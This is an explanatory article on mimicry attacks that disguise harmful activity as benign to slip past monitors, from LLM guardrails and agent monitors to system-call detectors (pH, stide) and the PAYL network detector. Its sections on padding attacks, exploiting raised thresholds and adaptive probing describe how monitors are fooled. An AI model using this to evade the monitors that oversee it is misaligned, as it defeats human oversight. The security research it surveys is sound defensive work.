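# Attacks that imitate benign activity to get past AI input and output monitors

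## What a monitor measures and what it means to imitate benign activity

In computer security, a monitor is a program or model that inspects activity on a system and then allows, flags or blocks it. Antivirus software monitors files, and a spam filter monitors email. Companies that offer large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to respond to what a user types) now use monitors too, to catch, for example, requests for help with a crime or answers that would provide it. One way attackers get past a monitor is to make harmful activity look like the ordinary activity it allows. Security researchers call this a mimicry attack, a term from early-2000s research on software that monitors computers for break-ins.

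Mimicry is possible because no monitor measures harm directly. Monitors measure only surface patterns, such as the words in a message, its length and format, the order in which a program opens files, or how often each byte value appears in network traffic. Any of these patterns can occur with or without harmful activity.

### Signatures, anomalies and lists

Most of the vocabulary comes from intrusion detection, the branch of security that builds monitors for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) divides detection methods into two types. A signature detector looks for known marks of attacks, which someone has to write down in advance. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it.

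Signature detectors work quickly on attacks that people have already studied, but they tend to miss new ones until someone updates the signature database. Anomaly detectors may catch new attacks, as well as employees who abuse legitimate access. However, *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* (Li and Das, 2018) points out that some intrusions stay within the bounds of normal behaviour and some harmless activity falls outside them. That harmless activity causes false alarms. An attacker who imitates benign activity tries to keep the intrusion within the bounds.

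A simpler monitor checks activity against a list. A blocklist names what to stop and lets everything else through, while anything not on an allowlist of trusted activity is stopped or examined. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), an earlier version of the same paper, mentions this as a choice between permitting and denying by default. An attacker can get past a blocklist by not resembling anything on it, but getting past an allowlist requires resembling something on the list.

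Many monitors produce a score and flag any case that scores above a threshold the operator picks. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, until the monitor flags everything and is useless despite its perfect detection rate. Axelsson gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

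Operators often decide how many false positives they can accept, run the monitor on a collection of benign examples, and set the threshold that keeps the number of flags within that limit. A threshold that meets the limit on one kind of benign input can exceed it on another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports on a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. When its threshold was set on harmless prompts that contained alarming words, the classifier flagged 59% of a different group of harmless prompts, which were written in the style of an attack. The language model itself refused only 4% of that second group.

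### Guardrails around a language model

A monitor that checks a language model's inputs or outputs is called a guardrail. An input guardrail checks the user's message before the model answers, while an output guardrail checks the answer before the user sees it or as the model writes it. The main threats on the input side are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets it to produce what its safeguards should refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, to redirect it.

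Often the guardrail is itself a language model with written instructions on what to block. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the guardrail reads a query and outputs 1 to block it or 0 to pass it. Its designers track the share of malicious queries it misses and the share of benign queries it lets through. When the monitored model is an agent that carries out tasks with software tools, the monitor can read more than messages. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, the monitor receives the task together with either the finished solution or the whole sequence of steps the agent took.

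A guardrail of this kind reads the entire text, but only some features of the text affect its answer. Unlike with an older monitor, nobody wrote these features down, so the designers may not know what they are. Much information is also missing from the text. A nurse and a poisoner can type exactly the same question about a dangerous dose, and no monitor can tell them apart from the message alone.

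### The two conditions for imitation

A monitor inspects an item x and bases its decision only on m(x), which is everything it measures about x. It therefore treats two items with the same measurements the same way. A mimicry attack is designed so that its measurements match those of benign activity while its harmful effect remains.

The first is overlap, which requires some harmful item h and some benign item b with m(h) = m(b). The second is reach, which requires that the attacker can produce such an h with their access and knowledge, without losing the harmful effect. Overlap depends on the monitor and the world, while reach also depends on the attacker.

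Suppose a bank's monitor measures the amount and time of each transfer, and passes anything under 5,000 euros during office hours. A thief with a stolen password sends 4,000 euros to their own account at 11 a.m. The transfer passes because its measurements match those of an honest customer's 4,000-euro payment to a builder at the same hour. If the bank also measures the recipient, and passes only transfers to people the customer has paid before, almost no thefts will look like honest payments, because a transfer that passes would go to someone like the builder and wouldn't benefit the thief.

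The bank could reduce reach without changing the overlap, for example by allowing only one transfer a day. A thief who wants 100,000 euros could still send harmful transfers whose measurements look ordinary, but would need 25 days at 4,000 euros a day, and the customer would probably look at a statement before then.

Most attackers do not need to match benign activity exactly. If a monitor uses a threshold, an item only has to fall on the passing side. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) state that mimicry is possible if and only if at least one sequence of actions both achieves the attacker's goal and raises no alarm.

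*What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) describes a perfect monitor for running programs. It would see the complete state of the machine, including every register, device and memory cell, and correctly classify every possible state as safe or unsafe, so no attack could get past it by imitating benign activity. Real monitors observe only a few features, because observing all of them would take too much computation. Each combination of feature values therefore corresponds to a great many complete states, and when a monitor labels a combination safe, it also accepts any unsafe states that share it, which mimicry attacks exploit.

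Adding features divides activity into finer combinations, which removes some of the overlap between attacks and benign activity. Inoue and Somayaji argue that it also increases false positives in monitors that learn from past behaviour. The more features such a monitor distinguishes, the more examples it needs to cover all the normal combinations, and until then it flags honest activity that is new. They conclude that researchers had paid too much attention to mimicry and too little to false positives. The trade-off is hard to avoid, but their ranking of the two problems is open to doubt because they had in mind programs on ordinary computers, where they thought the scope for mimicry was limited.

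### Attacks that are easy to confuse with mimicry

An attacker can change an attack's appearance without making it look benign. Virus writers, for example, have long produced programs that rewrite their own code with each copy, so that no fixed signature matches them all. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) points out that the techniques of this kind available at the time made attacks look different from each other but could not make them look normal. Such variation can be enough to get past a signature detector, but an anomaly detector will still flag the attack if it looks unusual. To get past an anomaly detector, the attack must match the statistics of normal traffic, which is mimicry in the strict sense.

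Mimicry differs from corrupting the monitor's training data. An anomaly detector that keeps learning may come to accept an attack as normal if the attacker introduces it slowly enough. That attacker changes m, or the rule that the monitor applies to it, whereas a mimic changes x and leaves the monitor alone. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two kinds of attack by when they happen in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning happens while a model is being trained, and evasion, which includes mimicry, happens once the model is in use.

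Lastly, an attacker with enough control over a machine can switch the monitor off. For years ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, put both hiding from defences and breaking them under the heading "Defense Evasion". MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that version 19, of 28 April 2026, split this heading into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". MITRE's *Stealth* entry defines Stealth as blending in with legitimate activity while leaving the defensive systems intact. MITRE defines Defense Impairment as direct interference with those systems. Mimicry belongs under Stealth, which also includes attackers who just make as little noise as possible. The distinction matters a great deal in practice because disabling a monitor may leave a gap in the logs for somebody to notice, while a monitor fooled by mimicry keeps reporting normal activity.

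### Static tests and adaptive attackers

The usual way to evaluate a monitor is to collect attacks, run the monitor on them and count how many it flags. In this static test, the attacks are fixed and nobody designed them for this particular monitor. An adaptive attacker knows the monitor or can probe it, and changes the attack in response.

A monitor that flags 950 of 1,000 collected attacks has a 95% detection rate on that test. An attacker who can try things and see what gets through needs only one of the fifty misses, or a new attack like them, and can send it repeatedly. Against this attacker, the detection rate is close to zero until somebody notices. The 95% figure is still correct, but it is an average over the collected attacks, and the attacker doesn't have to use attacks that are typical of that set.

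Two recent papers show the same gap in their mathematics. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* defines the missed-attack rate as a probability over queries drawn independently from one unknown but fixed distribution. An adaptive attacker changes that distribution, so a guarantee about the old one no longer applies. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which analyses attackers who spread a harmful request over several messages, uses worst-case error rates in its theory, so its bounds hold for every attacker strategy. A defender would want this guarantee, but it is far harder to obtain, because measuring a worst case means searching through everything an attacker might do.

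A detector's score on a fixed set of attacks may not hold for new attacks, even if they weren't designed to evade it. Axelsson describes an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, with several signature detectors on a simulated network. Detection rates fell sharply on new attacks, although nobody had designed them to beat a particular detector. False alarm rates did not rise correspondingly, but he suspected that this was an artefact of the experiment, because the experimenters had varied the attacks between training and test but left the background traffic much the same. The detectors were therefore not tested on new kinds of benign activity.

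Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the monitor works, reasoning that the code of any popular product will leak. Adaptive tests start from that assumption or a weaker one, such as that the attacker can send queries and see which ones fail. Many are red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. If the testers fail, that shows only that those people found no way through in the time they had. NIST notes that many machine learning defences rest on this kind of evidence rather than on proof, and may fail against the next technique somebody discovers.

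### Why rare attacks lead to loose thresholds

Suppose a language-model service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 10 of which are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of harmful exchanges (the detection rate) and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones (the false positive rate).

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Passed | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

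Of 1,009 flags, 9 are right, which is under 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure directly. The chance that a flagged exchange is harmful equals

(0.00001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009.

A better detection rate barely helps, because even if the monitor caught all ten harmful cases, the share of correct flags would still be just under 1%. At 90% detection, the false positive rate would have to drop to about one in 111,000 for half the flags to be correct. People who hear "90% detection, 0.1% false positives" rarely guess this because they ignore how rare the harmful cases are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

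Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection using a small hypothetical site. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day and suffer two intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are correct. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are correct, even with perfect detection. In the published tests he examined, several detectors, including the anomaly detectors, had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed. Some of the signature detectors came close to the rate he required.

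The same arithmetic applies to language-model monitors. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that HERALD, a monitor for prompts, wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts on average over seven collections. Even a rate of 1.2% would produce about 12,000 false flags in the million exchanges above. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether other models' answers concealed a manipulative intention. The share of its flags that were correct was high only when manipulative answers were common, and it collapsed when they made up just 5% of the total.

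The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is mostly guesswork. Axelsson admitted that his own probabilities were subjective. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee an AI system's misconduct, assumes that 8% of cases are bad, a figure borrowed from the rate of malicious user queries because there was no better one. At 8%, almost 99% of the flags in the example above would be correct. A service that attracts many attackers, or a monitor that sees only traffic already flagged as suspicious, may have little or no base-rate problem. For a monitor that reads everything a large public service handles, the one-in-100,000 end of the range seems the better guide.

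Some operators who receive a thousand false flags and nine true ones stop looking at them. Axelsson cites studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills which suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also repeats an old burglars' saying that the time to tackle an alarm system is during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. If the monitor blocks automatically, a thousand users are wrongly refused, and they complain or leave. Either way, the operator has a reason to raise the threshold.

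Suppose the operator raises the threshold until 10 benign exchanges in the million are flagged instead of 1,000. The false positive rate is now 0.001%, and the remaining flags are worth reading. But 990 benign exchanges that used to be flagged now pass, and they are more unusual and score higher than the other benign exchanges that pass. An attacker can now get through by imitating one of those 990 rather than a typical user. If the score is at all accurate, these exchanges also resemble harmful ones more closely, so the attacker has less to disguise and gives up less of the harmful effect.

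## System-call monitors and the first mimicry attack, 2002

Mimicry attacks became well known through research on monitors that watch system calls. A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system, for example to open a file, send data over the network or start another program. A program can do calculations without system calls, but it needs them to change almost anything outside its own memory. An attacker who takes over a program therefore usually has to make system calls to do lasting damage, and a monitor can record them.

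### Learning the normal order of calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed an anomaly detector modelled on the immune system, which attacks what it does not recognise as part of the body. The detector learns each program's normal behaviour separately. The researchers focused on programs that run with full privileges, because these can do the most harm and tend to behave regularly.

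In its simplest form, the detector logs the program's calls in order while nobody is attacking. It then slides a window six calls wide along the log, one call at a time, and stores every distinct run of six. Later it slides the same window along new activity and counts mismatches, the runs that are not in its record. The detector keeps only the names of the calls, not their arguments (the details of a request, such as which file to open), their timing or whether they succeeded. Forrest and colleagues knew that some intrusions might show up only in such details, and wanted to see how well the detector would work without them.

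They tested the idea mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages that covered as many normal uses as they could think of, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. The log contained almost no new patterns after about the first 3,000 calls. When they ran known attacks, one that used an unusual command-line option to overwrite files caused 95 mismatches, or 4.1% of the comparisons. The attack with the weakest signal caused 24 mismatches, or 0.3%.

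The 1996 version saved space by storing pairs of calls instead of whole runs. It recorded, for instance, that a read can come two places after an open. A later version, stide, stores the runs themselves. Pairs are more permissive, because a run passes if each of its pairs has occurred somewhere, even if the whole run never has. Forrest and colleagues estimated that their sendmail record permitted about 0.00005% of the possible runs of six calls, given the roughly 180 system calls in Unix. That is about 17 million of 34 trillion runs. The training log was 1.5 million calls long, so at least 15 million of the permitted runs had never occurred in it.

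The designers expected to miss intruders who logged in with somebody else's password and attacks that grab a file in the moment before a privileged program restricts access to it. In both cases, the program makes its usual system calls.

### Slowing a program down

Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, built the detector into the core of the Linux operating system and gave it a way to respond. They called the result pH, short for process homeostasis. It uses the pair version of the record, and counts how many of a program's last 128 calls were anomalous. If that number is m, and m is above zero, pH delays every further call by

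delay = f × 2ᵐ

where the operator chooses the factor f. In their tests f was 4 and the unit was a hundredth of a second. One recent anomaly therefore costs 0.08 seconds per call and four cost 0.64 seconds, while fifteen cost about 22 minutes.

The designers chose delays because they thought false positives were impossible to eliminate. A monitor that kills a program at the first anomaly will regularly kill legitimate programs. In pH, an isolated false alarm delays the program by a fraction of a second at a time, while a burst of anomalies slows it almost to a halt.

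Delays alone did not stop every attack. An intruder who used a secret password hidden in a remote-login program caused five anomalies but still got in, over a very slow connection. The intruder failed when pH was also set to refuse any request by an anomalous program to start another program. An attack through sendmail ran into delays of at least two hours. pH also caused problems in ordinary use. Delaying the program that controls the screen could freeze a user's whole session, and the behavior of some large programs varied so much that pH never formed a stable record of what was normal for them.

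Any user of the machine could read pH's records of normal behaviour. Somayaji and Forrest warned that an attacker could use these records to design an attack that was harder to detect. Because pH delayed a program only when its system calls didn't match the records, an attack that caused no mismatches would run at full speed.

### How short runs permit long sequences

A toy detector shows why such an attack might exist. Suppose a program can make six different calls, A to F, and the detector stores runs of three calls instead of six. If the program produces two logs during training, ABCD and EBCF, the detector stores ABC and BCD from the first, and EBC and BCF from the second.

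The sequence ABCF did not occur in training, and perhaps the program's own code could never produce it. But its only runs of three, ABC and BCF, are both in the record, so the detector finds no mismatches. In effect, anyone can start with one log and finish with another, as long as the two share a pair of consecutive calls.

Suppose that A reads a confidential file and F sends data to the internet. The honest program does one or the other, never both. An attacker who does A and then immediately F gets caught, because no stored run contains AF. The attack passes if the attacker puts B and C in between and they don't interfere with the theft. If the logs had also included BCBC, the record would gain BCB and CBC, and the detector would accept ABCBCF, ABCBCBCF and every longer sequence that repeats BC in the same way.

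A window of four would catch ABCF, since that run never occurred, but an attacker could still join two logs that share three consecutive calls. With the six-call window, the logs have to share five.

In *Why 6?* (2002), Tan and Maxion used the term "minimal foreign sequence" for sequences like ABCF, which never occurred in training although every shorter piece of them did. They generated artificial logs a million entries long, inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine entries, and ran stide with windows from two to fifteen. Stide detected an inserted sequence only if the window was at least as long as the sequence. With a shorter window there were no mismatches to count, so changing the threshold could not help.

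Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, had found that the window needed to be at least six calls long to detect every intrusion in their data, but not why. Tan and Maxion repeated the tests and traced the requirement to a single log of one sendmail attack. Their explanation was that the shortest minimal foreign sequence in that log was six calls long. If so, the six-call minimum depended on which attacks had been collected, and an attacker could try to build one that needed a longer window.

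### Two sets and their overlap

Wagner and Soto checked their condition for mimicry by calculating whether two sets overlap: the sequences of calls that the detector accepts, and the original attack along with all variants that have the same effect. The idea also applies to monitors that compare the byte statistics of network traffic, where the sets would contain packets.

Both sets are usually infinite, so nobody can compare them by listing their members, but each can often be described by a finite automaton, a diagram of states with arrows showing which input leads from one to the next. For the detector, each state is the last five calls. A new call leads to the next state if it and those five form a stored run of six, and otherwise to an alarm state with no way out. The starting state is the five calls the program made just before the attacker took control.

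The attack is a list of necessary calls, m1 to mn, with any number of harmless calls in between. Let N stand for any call that has no effect on the attack and let the asterisk mean "zero or more". The second set is then

`N* m1 N* m2 N* ... mn N*`

A program can follow both diagrams at once and search for a path that completes the attack without reaching the alarm state. In the cases Wagner and Soto tried, the search took less than a second. The method also handles detectors that tolerate a few mismatches. The detector's diagram only needs a counter, and the set of sequences it accepts gets larger.

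If the search finds a path, the detector accepts a harmful sequence. Finding no path is a weaker result, because the search covers only the variants included in the diagram, and the attacker might be able to get the same benefit another way.

### Why an attack has so many variants

The harmless calls make the second set very large. Some system calls never change anything, such as asking for the program's own identification number. Many others have no effect if they fail, and a program can make nearly any call fail by giving it an invalid argument, such as by trying to open a file that does not exist. The detector ignores the argument and the failure, so it records an ordinary "open". Wagner and Soto were surprised at how easy it was to neutralise calls this way, and found only a handful that could not be, one of which ends the program.

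If an attack has eight necessary calls and there are 100 kinds of harmless filler call, adding one filler call gives up to 900 variants, adding two gives up to 450,000, and adding three gives up to 165 million. The attacker needs one of these variants to match the program's record.

Because the detector ignores system-call arguments, it also can't distinguish a request to read a standard library file from a request to overwrite the file that stores users' passwords. The attacker can therefore open the password file at any point where the program normally opens a file. Attackers can also merge repeated calls into one, change the order of some steps, or replace a call with another that does the same job.

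The argument relies on the attacker being able to take control of a program unnoticed, which was realistic for many attacks of the period. In a buffer overflow, the attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for, and the excess changes what the program does next. The takeover itself involves no system call, so a system-call monitor can only detect what the attacker does afterwards.

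The attack also relies on the attacker knowing roughly what is in the record. Forrest and colleagues had hoped that each site's record would be unique, so that an attack that succeeded at one site would fail at another. Wagner and Soto thought an attacker could easily collect records from several similar machines and use only the runs common to all of them. They did not test this, and it is probably the weakest part of their argument, because two servers with the same software may have users who do different things.

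### The experiment

pH was the only detector for which Wagner and Soto could get the source code. They installed it on a Linux machine and trained it on a program that serves files over the internet, using hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then picked an existing attack on that program, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected it.

After taking control, the attack makes 15 system calls. Nine are the same request to move up one directory, and the researchers merged these into one. They diagrammed this shorter attack, allowing harmless calls at any point, and searched for a version that matched the program's normal record. The search found none. Three of the necessary calls could not be reached from anything in that record, so adding harmless calls would not hide them.

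The researchers then changed the attack by hand. One of the three calls created a directory, and they could use an existing directory instead. The other two gave the attacker an interactive command line. They replaced this with a fixed action, creating a secret account with full privileges. The new version needed eight calls, and the search found a sequence with no mismatches. The sequence is more than 130 calls long, and all but those eight are padding.

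With the search program already written, the work took a few hours. Because the sequence causes no mismatches, changing pH's threshold would not help detect it. The researchers also checked the sequence with stide, using the record from the same training. Stide is stricter than pH, so a sequence it accepts should also get past pH.

They never turned the sequence into a working attack or ran one against a machine protected by pH. They tested one attack on one program, with one configuration of one operating system. They did not estimate how much skill an attacker would need, or how many security holes would give an attacker enough control to run such a long sequence. They also did not try a newer version of pH, which had a window of nine calls. They concluded that the risk existed but they could not say how large it was.

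The detector was also trained on a narrow sample, two days of downloads, but this probably biased the test in the detector's favour. Training on more varied use could only have added to the sequences it accepted, which would have meant fewer false alarms but given the attacker more sequences to work with.

The failed first search shows that the detector did constrain the attacker, who could no longer open a command line without being noticed. The attacker had to settle for an alternative, which in this case was nearly as harmful. An attacker with a more specific goal might have had no acceptable substitute.

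A second team had independently reached a similar result a month earlier. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, presented a method for finding a detector's weaknesses and altering common attacks to exploit them. Inoue and Somayaji credit this team with the first working mimicry attacks on stide, and trace the idea to a short passage that Wagner published with Drew Dean in 2001. Because two teams reached similar results, the finding is less likely to be peculiar to one file server, although both teams attacked detectors from the same family.

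### Checking arguments and results

Wagner and Soto suggested that detectors should check whether calls fail and what error they return. A program that suddenly makes dozens of invalid requests would then stand out. This stops attackers from padding an attack with calls that are meant to fail, but they can still use calls that succeed and change nothing important, such as opening a file and closing it again.

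They also recommended checking system-call arguments, which further limits attackers because a request to open the password file no longer passes as a request to open a library. Filler calls also become riskier, because calls designed to do nothing often have strange arguments. According to Inoue and Somayaji, a 2003 detector by Christopher Kruegel and colleagues caught the Wagner and Soto sequence for this reason.

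Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006), in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, describe a detector of this type in detail. It builds a separate profile for each call that a program uses, and several models judge each argument. One model looks at the length of text arguments, such as file names. During training it calculates their mean length μ and variance σ². If a new argument has length l, and l is greater than μ, the model gives it the probability

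p = σ² ÷ (l − μ)²

This comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can be far from its mean, whatever its distribution. The limit is uninformative when the formula gives more than 1. If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 25, a name of 30 characters gets a probability of 0.25, and one of 220 characters gets about 0.0006. Many attacks of the time delivered code as a very long argument, and padding it would only lower the probability further. Another model checks how unevenly characters are distributed, since ordinary file names use a few characters often and most characters never. The detector then combines the results into a single score.

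Mutz and colleagues assume that an attack shows up in the arguments of system calls and that those arguments differ substantially from normal ones. They report that both assumptions held up reasonably well on their test data, which included attacks that earlier detectors had missed. But they chose what to measure by studying known attacks, and they acknowledge that future ones might look normal by the same measures. An attacker who overwrites a file that has a short, ordinary name and sits in a folder the program often uses might well go undetected.

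Kruegel and his colleagues' detector also ignores the order of calls, so an attacker can make calls in an order the program never would, as long as each call looks normal by itself. The researchers had suggested adding a sequence detector, which would require the attacker to get past both detectors.

### Checking where a call comes from

Other researchers looked at which part of a program makes each system call. When one function calls another, it saves a return address in memory so that the program can resume there afterwards. The list of these addresses, the call stack, shows how the program reached its current point. Injected code that calls "open" produces a different call stack from the program's own code, even if its system calls follow the program's normal order.

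Inoue and Somayaji review several such detectors. In 2001 R. Sekar and colleagues linked each call to the address of the instruction that made it, although their main aim was better performance. Two years later Henry Feng and colleagues added the rest of the call stack, and their detector could catch the Wagner and Soto attack. In the toy example, the B and C in the ABCD log come from a different place in the program than the B and C in EBCF. A detector that can tell them apart stops the attacker from switching from one log to the other.

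The attacker can respond by using the program's own code. The injected code arranges memory so that control will return to it, then jumps to a place in the program that makes the desired call. Kruegel and others showed that such attacks were difficult but possible, and automated much of the work. A further defence keeps a copy of the call stack inside the operating system, where the attacker cannot forge it. The attacker then has to use call sequences that are normal for the part of the program they have taken over. This considerably narrows their options, but the defence also makes the program interrupt its work for the operating system far more often. More recent detectors use context from beyond a single program by linking activity across the whole computer into a graph.

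### Keeping the record small

A third recommendation was to make the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. An attacker can use any run stored in the record, and the first search failed because it could not reach three calls. However, a smaller, more precise record produces more false positives.

Some designers tried to avoid this trade-off by working out what a program can do from its code, without any training. Such a detector should never flag the program for following its own instructions, so false positives largely disappear. It can also be precise about the call stack. But it accepts everything the code allows, including things no honest user does. Inoue and Somayaji give the example of the remote-login program with a secret password. The password was part of the code, so a model derived from the code would treat its use as normal. pH detected its use because nobody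 had used the password during training.

They also reexamined the attacks in the 1996 paper and found that only one of the successful ones, a buffer overflow, could reasonably have been turned into a mimicry attack. In the others, the attacker tricked the program into misusing its own features and could not freely choose its system calls. This is fair evidence of how much control mimicry requires, but weaker evidence of how common mimicry would become, because the people who wrote those attacks had no detector to evade. Somayaji had also helped create pH, so he was defending his own approach.

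Even a detector with a perfect model of a program's normal system calls would miss some attacks. Wagner and Soto give the example of a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third message from the head of a company. The program still opens, reads and sends messages in the same order as before.

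## Network monitors that compare byte statistics, 2004 to 2026

A network monitor can inspect an attack on its way to the target, before it is running inside a program where a system-call monitor could detect it. *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang and Stolfo, 2004) described PAYL, an anomaly detector that reads the content of network traffic. Networks carry data in packets, each with a header that holds addresses and a payload that holds the content. The payload is a string of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and in plain English text each byte stands for one character. Wang and Stolfo mainly wanted to catch new worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, before anyone had written a signature for them.

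### How PAYL scores a packet

During training, PAYL measures how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in normal packets. It stores the average frequency of each value and its standard deviation, which says how much that frequency varies between packets. It keeps separate profiles for different services, such as web and email, and for different packet lengths, because a short web request and a long file upload contain different characters. The score of a new packet is its distance from the matching profile:

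d = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| ÷ (σᵢ + α)

Here xᵢ is the frequency of byte value i in the packet, and yᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that frequency in training. The sum runs over all 256 byte values. The small constant α prevents division by zero when a value never occurred in training. PAYL flags the packet if d is above a threshold. A threshold of 256 allows the frequency of every byte value to be one standard deviation from its average.

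Suppose there were only three symbols, and ignore α:

| Symbol | Average | Standard deviation | Ordinary packet | Adds to score | Attack packet | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 8 |
| Total | | | | 1.5 | | 13 |

With a threshold of 3 (one standard deviation per symbol), the ordinary packet passes and PAYL flags the attack. The score doesn't depend on the order of the symbols, so any packet with 50% A, 30% B and 20% C scores exactly 0, regardless of its effect on the receiving machine.

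Wang and Stolfo set α to 0.001, so a byte value that never occurred in training adds 10 to the score even if it makes up only 1% of the packet. PAYL did well on web traffic because web requests consist almost entirely of printable characters, while the machine code in many attacks does not. In one test it caught nearly every web attack with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Across all services in a public collection of simulated attacks, it caught 57 of the 97 attacks visible in the payloads it read, with a false positive rate below 1% for each service. Email was harder because people write whatever they like in it. One attack was a fake email with a normal-looking link to a malicious website.

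Wang and Stolfo described the method as resistant to mimicry. They reasoned that an attacker would not know the target's normal byte frequencies and would have to watch its traffic for a long time to learn them.

### The disguised attacks of 2006

Fogla and colleagues tested this by building what they called polymorphic blending attacks, whose byte frequencies matched PAYL's profile. They assumed that the attacker knows which detector the target uses and already controls a computer that exchanges ordinary traffic with the target. They trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their own department, over four million packets, and let the attacker learn from the fifteenth day's traffic.

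The attacker's estimate of the profile for packets of a given length settled after watching 8 to 14 normal packets, or 18 to 40 for a version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes. The estimate can be rough, because the attack only has to score below the threshold. In principle a single packet is enough, since an attack that exactly matches the statistics of one real packet gets the same score.

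The researchers compared their attack with CLET, an earlier public tool that pads attacks to bring their byte frequencies closer to normal. In packets of 1,460 bytes, PAYL caught every CLET attack with a threshold of 355. The new attack, spread over three packets, got past PAYL at a stricter threshold of 74.5.

Lowering the threshold mostly forced the attacker to split the attack across more packets, which left more room in each for harmless filler. The table gives the smallest number of packets that got the whole attack past PAYL, first for the version that counts single bytes and then for the version that counts byte pairs.

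| False positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |

In the bottom row of the table, PAYL flags a tenth of all benign packets, too many false alarms for any operator to tolerate given how rare attacks are, and the attack still gets through. The extra packets were very little burden for this attacker, because the attack already had to send about 10 kilobytes to trigger the flaw it exploited, more than any entry in the table requires. An attack that had to fit into one short packet would have been much more constrained.

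Counting pairs preserves some information about order, but it raised the scores of benign traffic as well as disguised attacks. The 418-byte training packets contained 106 different byte values and 4,325 different pairs, and new pairs kept appearing as training went on. The threshold for these packets had to rise from about 126 to about 562 to keep false positives at 0.1%. Fogla and colleagues concluded that pairs were only marginally better. Even that may overstate the benefit, because in the table the pair version forced the attacker to use more packets in three of the twelve cases and fewer in four.

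The experiment covered one attack, one network and the first version of PAYL. A newer version kept several profiles for each packet length. Fogla and colleagues expected this change only to make the attacker watch traffic for longer, but they did not test it. PAYL's designers had called the method resistant to mimicry, but two years later they wrote that most researchers, themselves included, had correctly suspected that it was easy to blind.

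### A hard problem with easy cases

The first disguises used tricks suited to PAYL. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) asked whether a program could find a disguise for any detector of this kind. They described each detector as a finite automaton, as Wagner and Soto had done for system calls, in some cases with a probability on each transition. They then asked whether consistently replacing each byte value in the attack with another could produce content that the automaton accepts.

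They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed disguise is easy to check by running it through the automaton, but finding one is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such problems quickly.

The proof starts from an NP-complete logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition names three settings, such as "x is yes, y is no or z is yes", and at least one of the three must hold. Fogla and Lee showed how to turn any such puzzle into an attack and a monitor. Each variable becomes a choice between two replacements for a byte value, and each condition becomes a stretch of the attack that the monitor accepts only if the replacements satisfy the condition. A disguise gets past this monitor exactly when it solves the puzzle, so a fast method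 for finding disguises would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast. They also argued that the problem stays hard if the disguise may contain a fixed share of errors.

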